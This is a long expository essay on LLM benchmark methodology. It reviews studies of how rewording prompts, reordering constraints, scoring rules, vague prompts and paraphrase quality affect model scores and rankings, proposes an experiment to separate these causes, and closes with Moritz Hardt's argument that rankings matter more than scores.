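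Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, measured how much this affects comparisons. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions of existing benchmarks, and an annotator discarded the faulty versions, about 10 percent in one benchmark and 16 percent in another. With a third set of manually written paraphrases, the study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million combinations of model, instruction and test item. To see whether different instructions ranked the models alike, they computed Kendall's *W*:

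W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n)),

where *m* instructions each rank *n* models, Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model *i* receives, and R̄ is the average of those sums. *W* is 1 if every instruction produces the same ranking and approaches 0 as the rankings diverge.

Agreement was weakest on LMENTRY, a set of elementary language tasks such as writing a word that doesn't contain the letter "l". All ten LMENTRY tasks had a *W* between 0.27 and 0.54. Fifteen harder tasks from another benchmark, mostly reasoning problems, had values between 0.63 and 0.87. The choice of instruction made a statistically significant difference on 21 of these 25 tasks. In a smaller test of four OpenAI models on recognizing words that sound alike, GPT-3.5-Turbo was the best under one instruction and the worst under another with the same meaning. The LMENTRY tasks were the ten on which models had originally done worst,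 so they may exaggerate the problem. Of the 39 tasks, they are also the most similar to the checkable constraints in instruction-following benchmarks.

### What has changed in the models

Some models in the early experiments had been trained only to predict text, and needed examples in the prompt to infer what the evaluator wanted. Developers now train almost all widely used models to follow instructions, usually using human ratings of their replies. Webson and colleagues suggest that this training, along with more computing power and better data, may explain why GPT-4 behaved more like people, but they note that OpenAI had published too little for anyone to know. A 76-point swing in a 2023 model is therefore weak evidence about current models.

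Irrelevant text can still change the scores of recent models. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's question) with no apparent connection to the task. For mathematics problems, a filter rejected any prompt that contained words such as "equation" or "calculate". They then kept the five highest-scoring prompts, produced variations on them and repeated the process for three rounds. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2 percent on seven benchmarks with the winning prompts, compared with 59.8 percent with a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and 68.0 percent with prompts that a program had tuned to each benchmark. The smallest model in the study did slightly worse with irrelevant prompts than with the step-by-step one.

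These results are weaker evidence against understanding than they look. The question itself still specified the task, as it did for the people who ignored irrelevant sentences. The winning prompts were also chosen as the best of many candidates, while the standard prompts were not. Some baselines are suspiciously low. Qwen3.5-27B solved only 54.1 percent of GSM8K's grade-school problems with one standard prompt, against 92.0 percent with an irrelevant one, so part of the gap may come from whether the scoring program could find the answer. The study also steered models toward always choosing the first option, but it used prompts about being first, so the models were responding to a kind of meaning.

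### Synonyms and syntax

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, on questions reworded in two separate ways. They gave the models no worked examples. For the first rewording, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms and was told to preserve the meaning and specialist terms. For the second, a program parsed each sentence and picked a grammatical change that the sentence's structure allowed, such as turning active into passive. The same Llama model then made the change, leaving the words otherwise intact.

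Kostić and colleagues applied both to three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. SQuAD consists of questions with short answers taken from a passage, and they used a sample of 1,000. AMEGA has 20 clinical cases with 135 open questions. An LLM judge marks the answers against 1,337 criteria drawn from medical guidelines, and each case is worth up to 50 points.

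| | MMLU | SQuAD | AMEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop with synonyms | 7.72 points | 3.38 points | 1.25 points out of 50 |
| Average drop with changed syntax | 1.64 points | 2.72 points | 0.54 points out of 50 |
| Rank correlation with synonyms | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Rank correlation with changed syntax | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The SQuAD drops are in F1, which here measures the overlap in words between the reply and the correct answer. The rank correlation is Kendall's *τ*, which compares the order of the models before and after the rewording:

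τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

A *τ* of 1 means that the two orders are identical. Twenty-three models form 253 pairs, so a *τ* of 0.98 means that two or three pairs switched order, and 0.87 means that about 16 did.

In the table, synonyms lowered scores most on MMLU but hardly changed the ranking of models. On AMEGA, the score changes were small, even when doubled to match the 100-point scale of the other benchmarks, but the ranking changed more than on MMLU. The results differ because a ranking depends on how unevenly models lose points and how far apart they started. On MMLU, 20 of the 23 models lost between 5.7 and 10.2 points, so most fell by similar amounts. The other three were very small models that had started far below the rest.

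AMEGA scores are crowded at the top, where 15 of the 23 models had original scores between 34 and 40, so a small drop can change a model's rank. GPT-5-Nano originally scored 37.4 and GPT-4.1-mini 36.0. Synonym substitution lowered GPT-5-Nano's score by 1.9 points to 35.5 and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.3 to 35.7, which reversed their order.

Chance can also change the rankings when the gaps between models are small. The drop in AMEGA scores with synonyms was not statistically significant for 14 of the 23 models. A second run on the original questions would show how much of the reshuffling comes from ordinary variation in the models' answers or the judge's marks. The MMLU result is much more secure because the drop was highly significant for 22 models.

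Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract linguistic competence. Synonyms lowered MMLU scores more than grammatical changes did, which is consistent with this conclusion. But the synonym treatment was also stronger, since it could alter words throughout a question and its answer options, while the grammatical treatment rearranged only the main clause. On SQuAD, where the synonym treatment had to leave the answer intact, the two lowered scores by similar amounts. Some synonyms may also have changed what a question asked. Even after the rewording, the strongest model on MMLU, GPT-OSS-120b, answered about 76 percent of the questions correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so it must have recovered most of what the new wording meant.

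Larger models were not consistently more robust. The drop in score from substituting synonyms grew with model size on MMLU (a correlation of .84) but shrank on SQuAD and AMEGA (−.47 and −.67). The MMLU correlation is partly a floor effect, because the smallest model scored 13.3 percent on the original questions, which is below chance and left little room for a further drop.

### The same constraints in a different order

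Reordering a prompt's requirements avoids many of the doubts about synonyms because every word can stay the same. A user who asks for a post about sleep with at least 400 words, no commas and a title is asking for the same post whichever requirement comes first.

In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) combined 200 basic instructions with 10 sets of seven constraints, such as a required language or a ban on commas, and arranged each set in 12 orders. They ran the resulting 24,000 prompts on six models and scored the responses by fixed rules. They measured the difficulty of each type of constraint by how often models failed it. They then rated how closely each order ran from hardest to easiest, using the same formula as *τ*, on a scale from 1 (hardest first) to −1 (easiest first).

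Models generally did better when the hard constraints came first. Llama-3-8B met 53.3 percent of the constraints in the easiest-first order and 61.0 percent in the hardest-first order, and Qwen2.5-7B gained about 5 points. Even then, only 3.5 percent of Llama-3-8B's replies met all seven constraints, up from 2.0 percent. Most of the gain came from a few types of constraint. Compliance with a required language rose from 28.2 to 67.1 percent when that constraint moved toward the front, while compliance with the easiest type, adding elements such as a postscript, fell from 81.2 to 74.6 percent when it moved to the end.

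In a second version, the user supplied the constraints one message at a time and the evaluators graded only the final reply. Llama-3-8B's compliance ranged from 44.5 to 70.7 percent depending on the order. This range is less relevant to wording because the model wrote a new reply after each message, so the order changed the whole conversation. Compliance with the easiest type of constraint rose from 16.6 percent when it came first to 87.2 percent when it came last, which suggests that the model mostly obeyed the latest requests and lost track of earlier ones.

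Other studies disagree about which positions are favorable. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), which used prompts with up to 20 constraints, reports that most models followed constraints near the start of the list more reliably, but that Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better with later ones. In an experiment in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), with 2 to 12 constraints in random order, position explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation in success, and the direction of the effect kept changing.

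This near-zero result doesn't refute Zeng and colleagues, because it is the average effect of being first, second or third, and large opposite effects, like those for the language and postscript constraints, can cancel out in an average. It does count against any general rule that models neglect the end of a list. Shuffling the constraints can keep position from favoring one type over another, but the order in any single prompt may still suit one model better than another.

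The most recent of these experiments, *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026), used problems with a definite standard of success. It put established scheduling problems, such as assigning nurses to shifts, into plain English, and a program checked whether each schedule obeyed every hard constraint. The main comparison covered 13 models and 470 problems, each in a plain version and a version with its constraints shuffled. For each problem, it measured how much the shuffle changed the number of violations per assignment in the schedule.

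The median change exceeded the noise threshold for five models: Llama 4 Maverick (0.116), Llama 3.3 70B (0.091), Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.072), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.062) and GPT-5.4 (0.041). That count probably understates the sensitivity to order, because the threshold came from comparing random shuffles, which also differ in order. Claude Sonnet 4.6's violation rate differed by a median of 0.064 between two shuffles of the same problem. The study does not count it among the clearly sensitive models because moving from the plain order to a shuffled one changed the rate no more than that.

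GPT-5.5 was the most stable. Shuffling did not change its violation rate on at least three quarters of the problems. But when the names, phrasing and order all changed together, the share of problems for which it produced a valid schedule fell from 84.0 to 61.5 percent. Two annotators compared 100 of the reworded problems with their originals and found no errors of meaning. GPT-5.5 solved 98 percent of the job-shop problems, which assign jobs to machines, in both versions, but its success rate on one type of project-scheduling problem fell from 82 to 20 percent. A model can be stable when only the order changes and still be sensitive to a larger rewrite, especially on problems with many interlocking constraints.

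### Exact word counts on recent models

The cleanest current evidence comes from *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested a requirement much like the one in the sleep prompt. The study asked models to answer 100 simple questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. It varied only the sentence that stated the required length, whereas IFEval++, a related benchmark, also varies the requirements themselves. Each model answered every prompt three times, and a program counted the words in the whole reply. The main results exclude two of the 13 models, both from Google, because their replies were so short under every wording that the researchers suspected a fault in how they had collected the output.

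| Wording of the limit (N is the number of words) | 11 models | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.2% | 80.7% | 63.7% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 36.9% | 67.0% | 62.3% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 27.9% | 78.3% | 42.7% |
| Use no word count except N | 18.7% | 24.0% | 32.3% |

The last wording moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first place to fifth and reversed the order of 24.1 percent of the model pairs that the comparison could distinguish. Five people judged whether each wording required exactly N words. All five said yes to the first two wordings for every target, yet average compliance differed by 12.2 points between the two. At least 90 percent of the judgments for the other two wordings were also yes.

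Negative phrasing doesn't explain the pattern. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain version. The affirmative wording "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" lowered average compliance from 54.9 to 36.7 percent in a group of nine models, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 80.7 to 35.7 percent. The effect changed direction when the requirement was a reply in JSON, a strict data format, where the wording with "avoid" produced the best average result.

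Wording mattered less when the requirement was looser. When any length from 8 to 12 words was allowed, average compliance across six models was 89.4 percent with the plain version and 80.6 percent with the "avoid" version, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed above 98 percent under every wording. Exact word counts are hard for models that produce text in tokens, and changes in wording may affect a model more when it is near the limit of its ability. This would also fit GPT-5.5's uneven results on scheduling.

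The same program scored every reply by the same rules, so lenient or strict marking can't explain these differences. The human judgments show that people recognize what the wordings require, but not that people would comply equally well with all of them. Someone who reads "use no word count except eight" in a hurry might also slip, and the experiments with misleading prompts showed how unreliable assumptions about human behavior can be. The study ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off, and the developers of both models in the table have since released stronger ones. The figures support a claim about those models as tested, with short answers and strict limits.

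Whether a prompt's wording is a confound depends on the construct a benchmark is meant to measure. It is a confound if the construct is the ability to produce a given number of words. If the construct is following instructions as people actually phrase them, coping with different wordings is part of the ability, and a benchmark with a single template has poor content validity because it samples only one phrasing.

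### Memorized test items

A model may also do worse on a reworded question because it has seen the original. Benchmark questions published online can end up in training data along with their answers, and the model may then recognize the original wording but not the reworded version. If so, the original score was inflated, and the lower score is closer to the model's real ability. A developer would need new questions to fix this, whereas general brittleness would affect new questions too.

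Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested whether rewording questions affects the accuracy of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The test used about 600 grade-school science questions from the ARC benchmark, split evenly into an easier and a harder set. Each model answered the original questions and paraphrases written by the other model, with the answer options unchanged. Accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower on the paraphrases. The largest drop was Mistral's on the easier set, from 84 to 74 percent.

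The result is compatible with memorization but doesn't prove it. Navarro Carranza did not check whether the questions were in the training data, and found that some paraphrases added or left out information. Some answers also changed from wrong to right, which a lost memory cue would not explain. A better test would paraphrase questions written after the models' training ended. If paraphrasing those questions caused no drop, memorization would be the likely cause of the drop on the old ones.

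Memorization could explain part of the MMLU result, since the benchmark has been public since 2020 and larger models, whose scores dropped more, tend to memorize more. It explains the exact word count results poorly, because a memorized fact helps a model answer the question, but the score depended only on the number of words. It also doesn't easily explain the scheduling results, because the shuffled problems kept the same wording and changed only the order.

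Models may instead be familiar with certain ways of phrasing a request. Mizrahi and colleagues cite earlier work by Sun and colleagues, who found that models did better with instructions they had seen in training than with new paraphrases. "Answer using exactly eight words" is surely more common than "Use no word count except eight". If this familiarity is the cause, new test questions won't remove the effect as long as the template uses a standard phrase, and the score will overstate how well the model handles people who phrase requests differently.

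## The case that the test causes the swings in score

The tests used to show that models are sensitive to wording can themselves cause scores to swing. Some scoring rules reject correct answers in an unexpected format, some prompts omit the task, and some rewordings change the question. The model's behavior may therefore vary less than its scores do.

### Rigid scoring

The main evidence on scoring comes from Hua and colleagues, who ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were commercial models such as GPT-4o-mini. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they applied the heuristic method only to the open models, comparing the probabilities of the answer options. In the alternative method, the models wrote out replies, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each one matched the correct answer.

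The scoring method greatly affected how much Gemma-2-9B's accuracy varied across templates on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of the ARC science questions. With heuristic scoring, accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, it averaged 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

The paper also reports a range of 0.17 for the judge-scored accuracies, which can't be right given their standard deviation. Twelve values that span 0.17 have a standard deviation of at least 0.17 × √(1/24), or about 0.035, even if the other ten values are all exactly halfway between the extremes. A range of 0.017 would fit, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

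To compare rankings, Hua and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1)),

where *K* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. With four models, swapping two neighbors lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8. Averaged over all pairs of templates, ρ for the four open models on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.30 with heuristic scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

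Judging by the templates, comparing option probabilities can give misleading scores. One template asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that is about to comply gives most of its probability to the word "I" and very little to any of the options, so the scorer chooses among continuations that the model was unlikely to write. Word matching can also mislead. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the heuristic score measures word overlap, so "Fifty years" earns only half credit when the answer key has "50 years".

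Scoring by fixed rules can be more stable than this. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a scorer that recognizes equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's. MATH was a weak test of sensitivity to wording, though, because its templates differ only in the worked examples and in short labels such as "Problem" and "Solution".

Better models don't explain the stability either. Hua and colleagues tested the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, and its standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018 when the judge scored its answers. Some of the alarming results from early models may therefore have come from the scoring.

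On the multiple-choice benchmarks, however, the comparison replaced a fixed rule with the judge and also had the models write replies instead of only assigning probabilities to options. Applying a simple extraction rule to the same replies would show how much each change contributed.

The gains also varied between benchmarks. The two correlations in each row of the table below cover the same models. The last column comes from human annotators, who marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

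| Benchmark | Rank correlation, heuristic | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

On GPQA, the four open models still often changed rank when the judge scored their answers. Across all six benchmarks, the correctness of the answer was the same under every template for only 73 percent of questions. The average score can remain stable despite these changes if as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Random sampling can't explain many of the changes, since the models always chose the most probable next token.

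Hua and colleagues interpret the 73 percent as evidence that templates hardly matter. Agreement across all 12 templates is a strict standard. If each template had an independent 2.6 percent chance of changing the usual result, about 27 percent of questions would show at least one change. But the 52 percent on GPQA is hard to dismiss, even if many answers to such hard questions are close to guesses. People can mostly ignore these changes when comparing average scores, but not when asking a single question.

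The judge's decisions agreed closely with the annotators' majority votes (a kappa of .92 over all benchmarks), and replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the ARC-Challenge results. But the judge was always given the correct answer, which a judge of the sleep prompt would not have.

### When the format is part of the task

A scorer that considers only meaning can also hide a real failure. If a prompt requires JSON and the model gives the right answer in a form that no program can read, the scorer marks it correct even though the model hasn't followed the instruction.

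*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) measured format and meaning separately. Eight open models sorted 4,000 short news items into four categories. Each reply had to be a JSON object containing the category, a supporting quotation and three telling phrases from the text. The models did this three times with a base prompt and three times with each of three paraphrases. For two of the models, the results for format and meaning diverged widely.

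| | Base prompt | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: replies with readable JSON | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: same category as with base prompt | – | 94.1% | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3-8B: replies with readable JSON | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3-8B: same category as with base prompt | – | 82.7% | 91.9% | 93.9% |
| Prompt calls the three phrases a "list" | yes | no | yes | no |

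Chance doesn't explain the collapses, since Qwen2.5-7B produced readable JSON in all three runs for 98.4 percent of the news items with the base prompt. The paraphrases clearly affected both models, but mainly in the format of their replies. Five of the other six models produced readable JSON at least 84 percent of the time with every version of the prompt.

The last row of the table, taken from the prompts in the paper's appendix, gives a reason to doubt the paraphrases. Two of them left out the word "list", which made them less explicit than the base prompt, and Qwen2.5-7B failed with exactly those two. In the example that Maiti and Chowdhury print, it wrote the three phrases one after another without the square brackets that JSON requires for a list. Both paraphrases still required JSON, though, and the reply wasn't valid JSON. Llama-3-8B doesn't fit the pattern, since it failed with paraphrase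 2, which kept the word, and did well with paraphrase 3, which dropped it.

As with wording, whether these failures should lower a score depends on the construct. A missing bracket is a confound in a benchmark of news classification, so a scorer that ignores it gives a better measurement, but in a benchmark of instruction following the bracket is part of what the model had to get right. Similarly, if a prompt requires an exact number of words, a judge that accepts other lengths no longer measures whether the model followed the instruction.

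### Vague prompts

Some experiments use prompts that barely state the task. In a common setup for classifying film reviews, the prompt is a review followed by an unfinished sentence such as "All in all, the film was". The evaluator then checks whether the model gives a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. A model can understand the review and still give a higher probability to "great" or "a disappointment" than to either of those words.

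Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared such minimal prompts with prompts that state the task and list the permitted answers. They wrote or collected ten of each kind for seven datasets, three for text classification and four with multiple-choice questions. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models.

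On the multiple-choice datasets, performance varied by 20 to 30 percent across the minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3 percent across the full instructions. Average accuracy was 3 percent higher with full instructions, so their main benefit was reducing this variation.

The minimal prompts may have been unstable because they gave the permitted answers such low probabilities. For Llama-3.1-8B, these were between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹. A small change in wording can easily change which of several extremely unlikely answers ranks highest. Prompts that gave the permitted answers higher probabilities also tended to produce higher accuracy, with a correlation of .757 for Llama-3.1-8B and .337 for Llama-2-13B.

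Pecher and colleagues also looked inside the models to see whether vague prompts affect only the final output. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which produces a new set of numbers. For each layer, they trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct label from those numbers, and then tested it on new items. If a probe is accurate, its layer contains information about the answer, whether or not the model uses it.

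The probes did well from the middle layers onward. Their accuracy changed little with minimal prompts on the simpler tasks, classifying film reviews and news topics, but on the multiple-choice questions they were about 10 percent less accurate with minimal prompts than with full instructions. Vague prompts therefore seem to affect the models' internal processing as well as their output, which undercuts the paper's initial suggestion that the models solve the task internally whatever the prompt and fail only when they produce the output. The probe results don't establish how the models reach their answers, partly because the probes were quite flexible classifiers and may have learned part of the task themselves. Simpler linear probes fell below chance in the later layers.

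The difference in stability may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the full instructions resemble each other more than the minimal prompts do. All ten instructions for film reviews end with "Sentiment:", while the minimal prompts end with phrases as different as "my emotional reaction is" and "the film was". The last few words matter a great deal when the evaluator looks only at the next token.

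Full instructions didn't always help, either. All the models did better with minimal prompts on AG News, the news dataset that Maiti and Chowdhury used. Some smaller and older base models also did worse with full instructions on the other classification datasets. The most consistent remedy was to include two worked examples per category, especially with models trained to follow instructions.

Vague prompts can't explain every swing in score. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that studies with well-specified prompts, including the one by Mizrahi and colleagues, also found large effects, and the exact word-count prompts were also well specified.

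The remedy is also harder to apply to ill-defined tasks. An evaluator could add an intended reader, a tone and a rule for counting words to the sleep prompt, and the scores would probably vary less. But many users type only the short version, which is a different task. If a benchmark keeps the short prompt, one reply may address insomniacs and another the parents of newborns. Neither choice is an error, so a scorer that rates one higher because of its audience would itself make the scores swing.

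### Whether the rewordings are equivalent

Kostić and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms lowered scores on MMLU. They illustrate their method with a question that asks which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The rewording changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities". It also changed "Expectancy-value", the name of another theory, to "Anticipation-benefit".

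Kostić and colleagues had instructed the rewriting model to keep specialist terms, but it didn't do so here. A student who knows the name of Maslow's theory could recognize it in the original but would have to work out the answer from the new version. The student could still do so, because a ladder suggests an order, but the question is now harder and tests something slightly different. The paper reports no human check of the rewordings, so it is unclear how many other questions changed this way.

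A rough calculation shows how much such damage could explain. Suppose that a share *d* of the reworded questions became impossible to answer, so that models could only guess among the four options. Then

drop in score = d × (original score − 25).

With *d* at 16 percent, the formula predicts that GPT-OSS-120b, which originally scored 86.1, should lose 9.8 points, and it lost 9.7. Gemma-3-1B, which originally scored 38.8, should lose 2.2 and lost 2.7. The formula is less accurate for Qwen3-4B, which should lose 6.6 points and lost 9.7. Damaged questions could produce much of the pattern, including the larger losses of stronger models. Brittle models could produce it too, since a model that is already guessing has few points to lose. Only checking the questions can distinguish the two explanations.

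*InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) comes close to a natural experiment on this point. The benchmark generates simulated research data together with questions whose answers are known exactly. Three language models each reworded the questions to sound more like a researcher's, and a manual audit estimated how many rewordings were equivalent to the originals.

| Source of the wording | Share judged equivalent | GPT-5.4 accuracy | Claude Opus 4.6 accuracy |
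|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | – | 49.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96% | 48.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78% | 43.0% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 39.1% | 27.8% |

The two models lost less than 2 points with the most faithful rewordings, but 10 and 16 points with the least faithful ones. An evaluator who had used only Gemma's versions and assumed they were equivalent would have concluded that both models were very brittle. The quality of the rewordings doesn't fully explain the losses, since Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost as much with Qwen's versions as with Gemma's.

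One of Gemma's rewordings changes the meaning of the question. The original is about files in which the pH is 4.0, 5.0 or 6.0, while the new version is about acidity that "ranged from 4.0 to 6.0", which would also include 4.5. Researchers often speak this loosely, so handling such wording is a useful ability, but it is different from giving consistent answers to the same question.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, checked their paraphrases more carefully. Three annotators rated a sample, and about 98 percent of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers tried several kinds of paraphrase on six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded each model's largest drop in score on each benchmark. These drops averaged 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and at most 1.18 points for the six open models. They averaged 5.66 points for GPT-5 with its reasoning set to a minimum,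 so the effect remains for at least one model even when the paraphrases are checked. The small drops may somewhat understate how sensitive the models are to wording, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have put the questions into more standard language.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as equivalent. Romanou and colleagues require that the correct answer stay the same and that no necessary information be lost, a test that "Ladder of necessities" might pass. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), annotators decided whether two questions "ask the exact same thing" and agreed with an automatic check on 96.9 to 98.0 percent of the pairs, depending on the benchmark. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats grading instructions as paraphrases even when they describe the grader's role differently, as in "You are an expert evaluator" and "Act as a judge".

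*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the task, the inserted content, the answer format and the scoring must stay fixed. Several of Hua and colleagues' templates would fail this standard because they number the options instead of lettering them, or require a different form of reply. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on measurement error, calls the choice of admissible prompts "a substantive decision, not a technical one". An evaluator testing how a model handles ordinary users should allow loose wordings that an evaluator of reading comprehension would exclude.

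### An experiment that would separate the causes

An evaluator could separate these causes by varying the wording, the scoring and the number of runs in a single experiment. The best starting point would be questions that have known answers and prompts that state the task fully.

A language model would first reword each prompt several times. At least two people who haven't seen any scores would then decide which rewordings ask for the same thing, using a criterion fixed in advance. The accepted and rejected rewordings should change a similar share of the words, because the amount of rewording can itself affect how often answers change. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports that as paraphrases of medical cases went from changing 5 percent of the tokens to 60 percent, the share of answers that changed on one question rose from 6 to 14 percent.

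Every model would answer each version of each prompt several times, because a model that samples its words can give different answers to the same prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they describe their estimate of the variation due to wording as an upper bound.

The arithmetic for removing this noise is simple. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under another. One run of each will disagree about correctness with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the same wording will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two from the first gives

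excess disagreement = (p − q)²,

which is zero if the wording makes no difference. The evaluator needs repeated runs of the rewordings as well as of the original, since either can be the noisier one.

Finally, a fixed rule and a semantic scorer, which compares a reply's meaning with the correct answer, would both mark every reply. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that an LLM judge can disagree with itself on an identical prompt, so the semantic scorer needs its own baseline. Repeating the same grading instruction measures only that noise, so *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends also rewording the instruction while keeping the replies fixed. People should also mark a sample of the replies.

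With invented numbers, the share of pairs of runs that disagree about correctness might look like this:

| Pairs of runs | Fixed rule | Semantic scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording twice | 4% | 4% |
| Original and accepted rewording | 14% | 7% |
| Original and unchecked rewording | 20% | 13% |

An evaluator who used unchecked rewordings and a fixed scoring rule would find 20 percent disagreement and might attribute all of it to brittleness. Chance accounts for 4 points, rewordings that changed the question for 6, and rigid scoring for 7. The remaining 3 points are the best estimate of the model's own sensitivity. They are not negligible, because an excess of 0.03 corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 17 points between *p* and *q*. Repeating the experiment with vague versions of the same prompts would show how much vagueness adds.

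None of the studies of scoring, vagueness or paraphrase described here combines all of these controls. The word-count experiment by Zhan and colleagues comes closest for a checkable requirement, because it used human checks of the wordings, repeated runs and an exact scorer. It still found large differences between wordings. For the sleep prompt, the semantic scorer would be the least reliable part of the design. Because there is no correct answer to compare against, the evaluator would need several people to mark the posts, and would have to measure how much they disagreed before attributing any swing to the model.

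## The case that rankings matter more than scores

Rewording the questions or changing the scorer can move every model's score and still leave the models in the same order. Someone choosing between two models mainly needs to know which is better. On this view, a benchmark can be useful without a settled definition of its construct, as long as it ranks models correctly or predicts how they will do elsewhere.

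### Hardt's argument

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes the case for rankings in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts the usual complaints, including that developers game benchmarks and that results often don't carry over to the real world. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked their test sets away, but they posted them online and reused them for years. Hardt wants to explain why benchmarks drove progress anyway.

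Hardt argues that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, although scores do not. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, yet it ranks popular models in largely the same order as ImageNet, and ImageNet's order holds on many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy collection from the web that resembles ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings rather than measurements of individual models.

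The ImageNot result is persuasive partly because every model design learned from the same pictures, and each picture had a label to check the answer against. Language models learn from different data, much of it secret, and a task such as writing a blog post about sleep has no correct answer to check against.

Hardt does not claim that rankings of language models are as dependable. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, summarizes his view of AI benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". The interview attributes the problems to three changes: unequal preparation, the merging of many tasks into one ranking, and a shortage of qualified graders.

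Unequal preparation arises because developers train on vast amounts of web text, and evaluators can't tell how much of it resembles the test. A worse model may rank higher because it trained on more of this material. Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same examples of the task before testing it, so that all are equally prepared. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found that after this adjustment, older and newer models showed the same relation between scale and accuracy on MMLU. Much of the newer models' apparent advantage at a given scale probably came from preparation.

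The adjustment suits researchers comparing training methods. Users get the model as its developer released it, with whatever practice it has had, so the unadjusted ranking may be more useful to them. Fine-tuning also requires examples with good answers, which would be harder to agree on for blog posts than for multiple-choice questions.

Merging tasks into one ranking is a problem because it works like an election in which each task's ranking of the models counts as a vote. Social choice theory, the study of voting rules, offers no perfect way to combine the votes. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weaker models then join. They come last on the tasks that A wins, but beat A on the task that B wins. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, which average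 2, while B's are still 2, 2 and 1, so B leads although neither model's answers have changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top models, and that more varied tasks make a ranking more sensitive to such irrelevant changes. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this problem, but tasks with widely spread scores then dominate the result.

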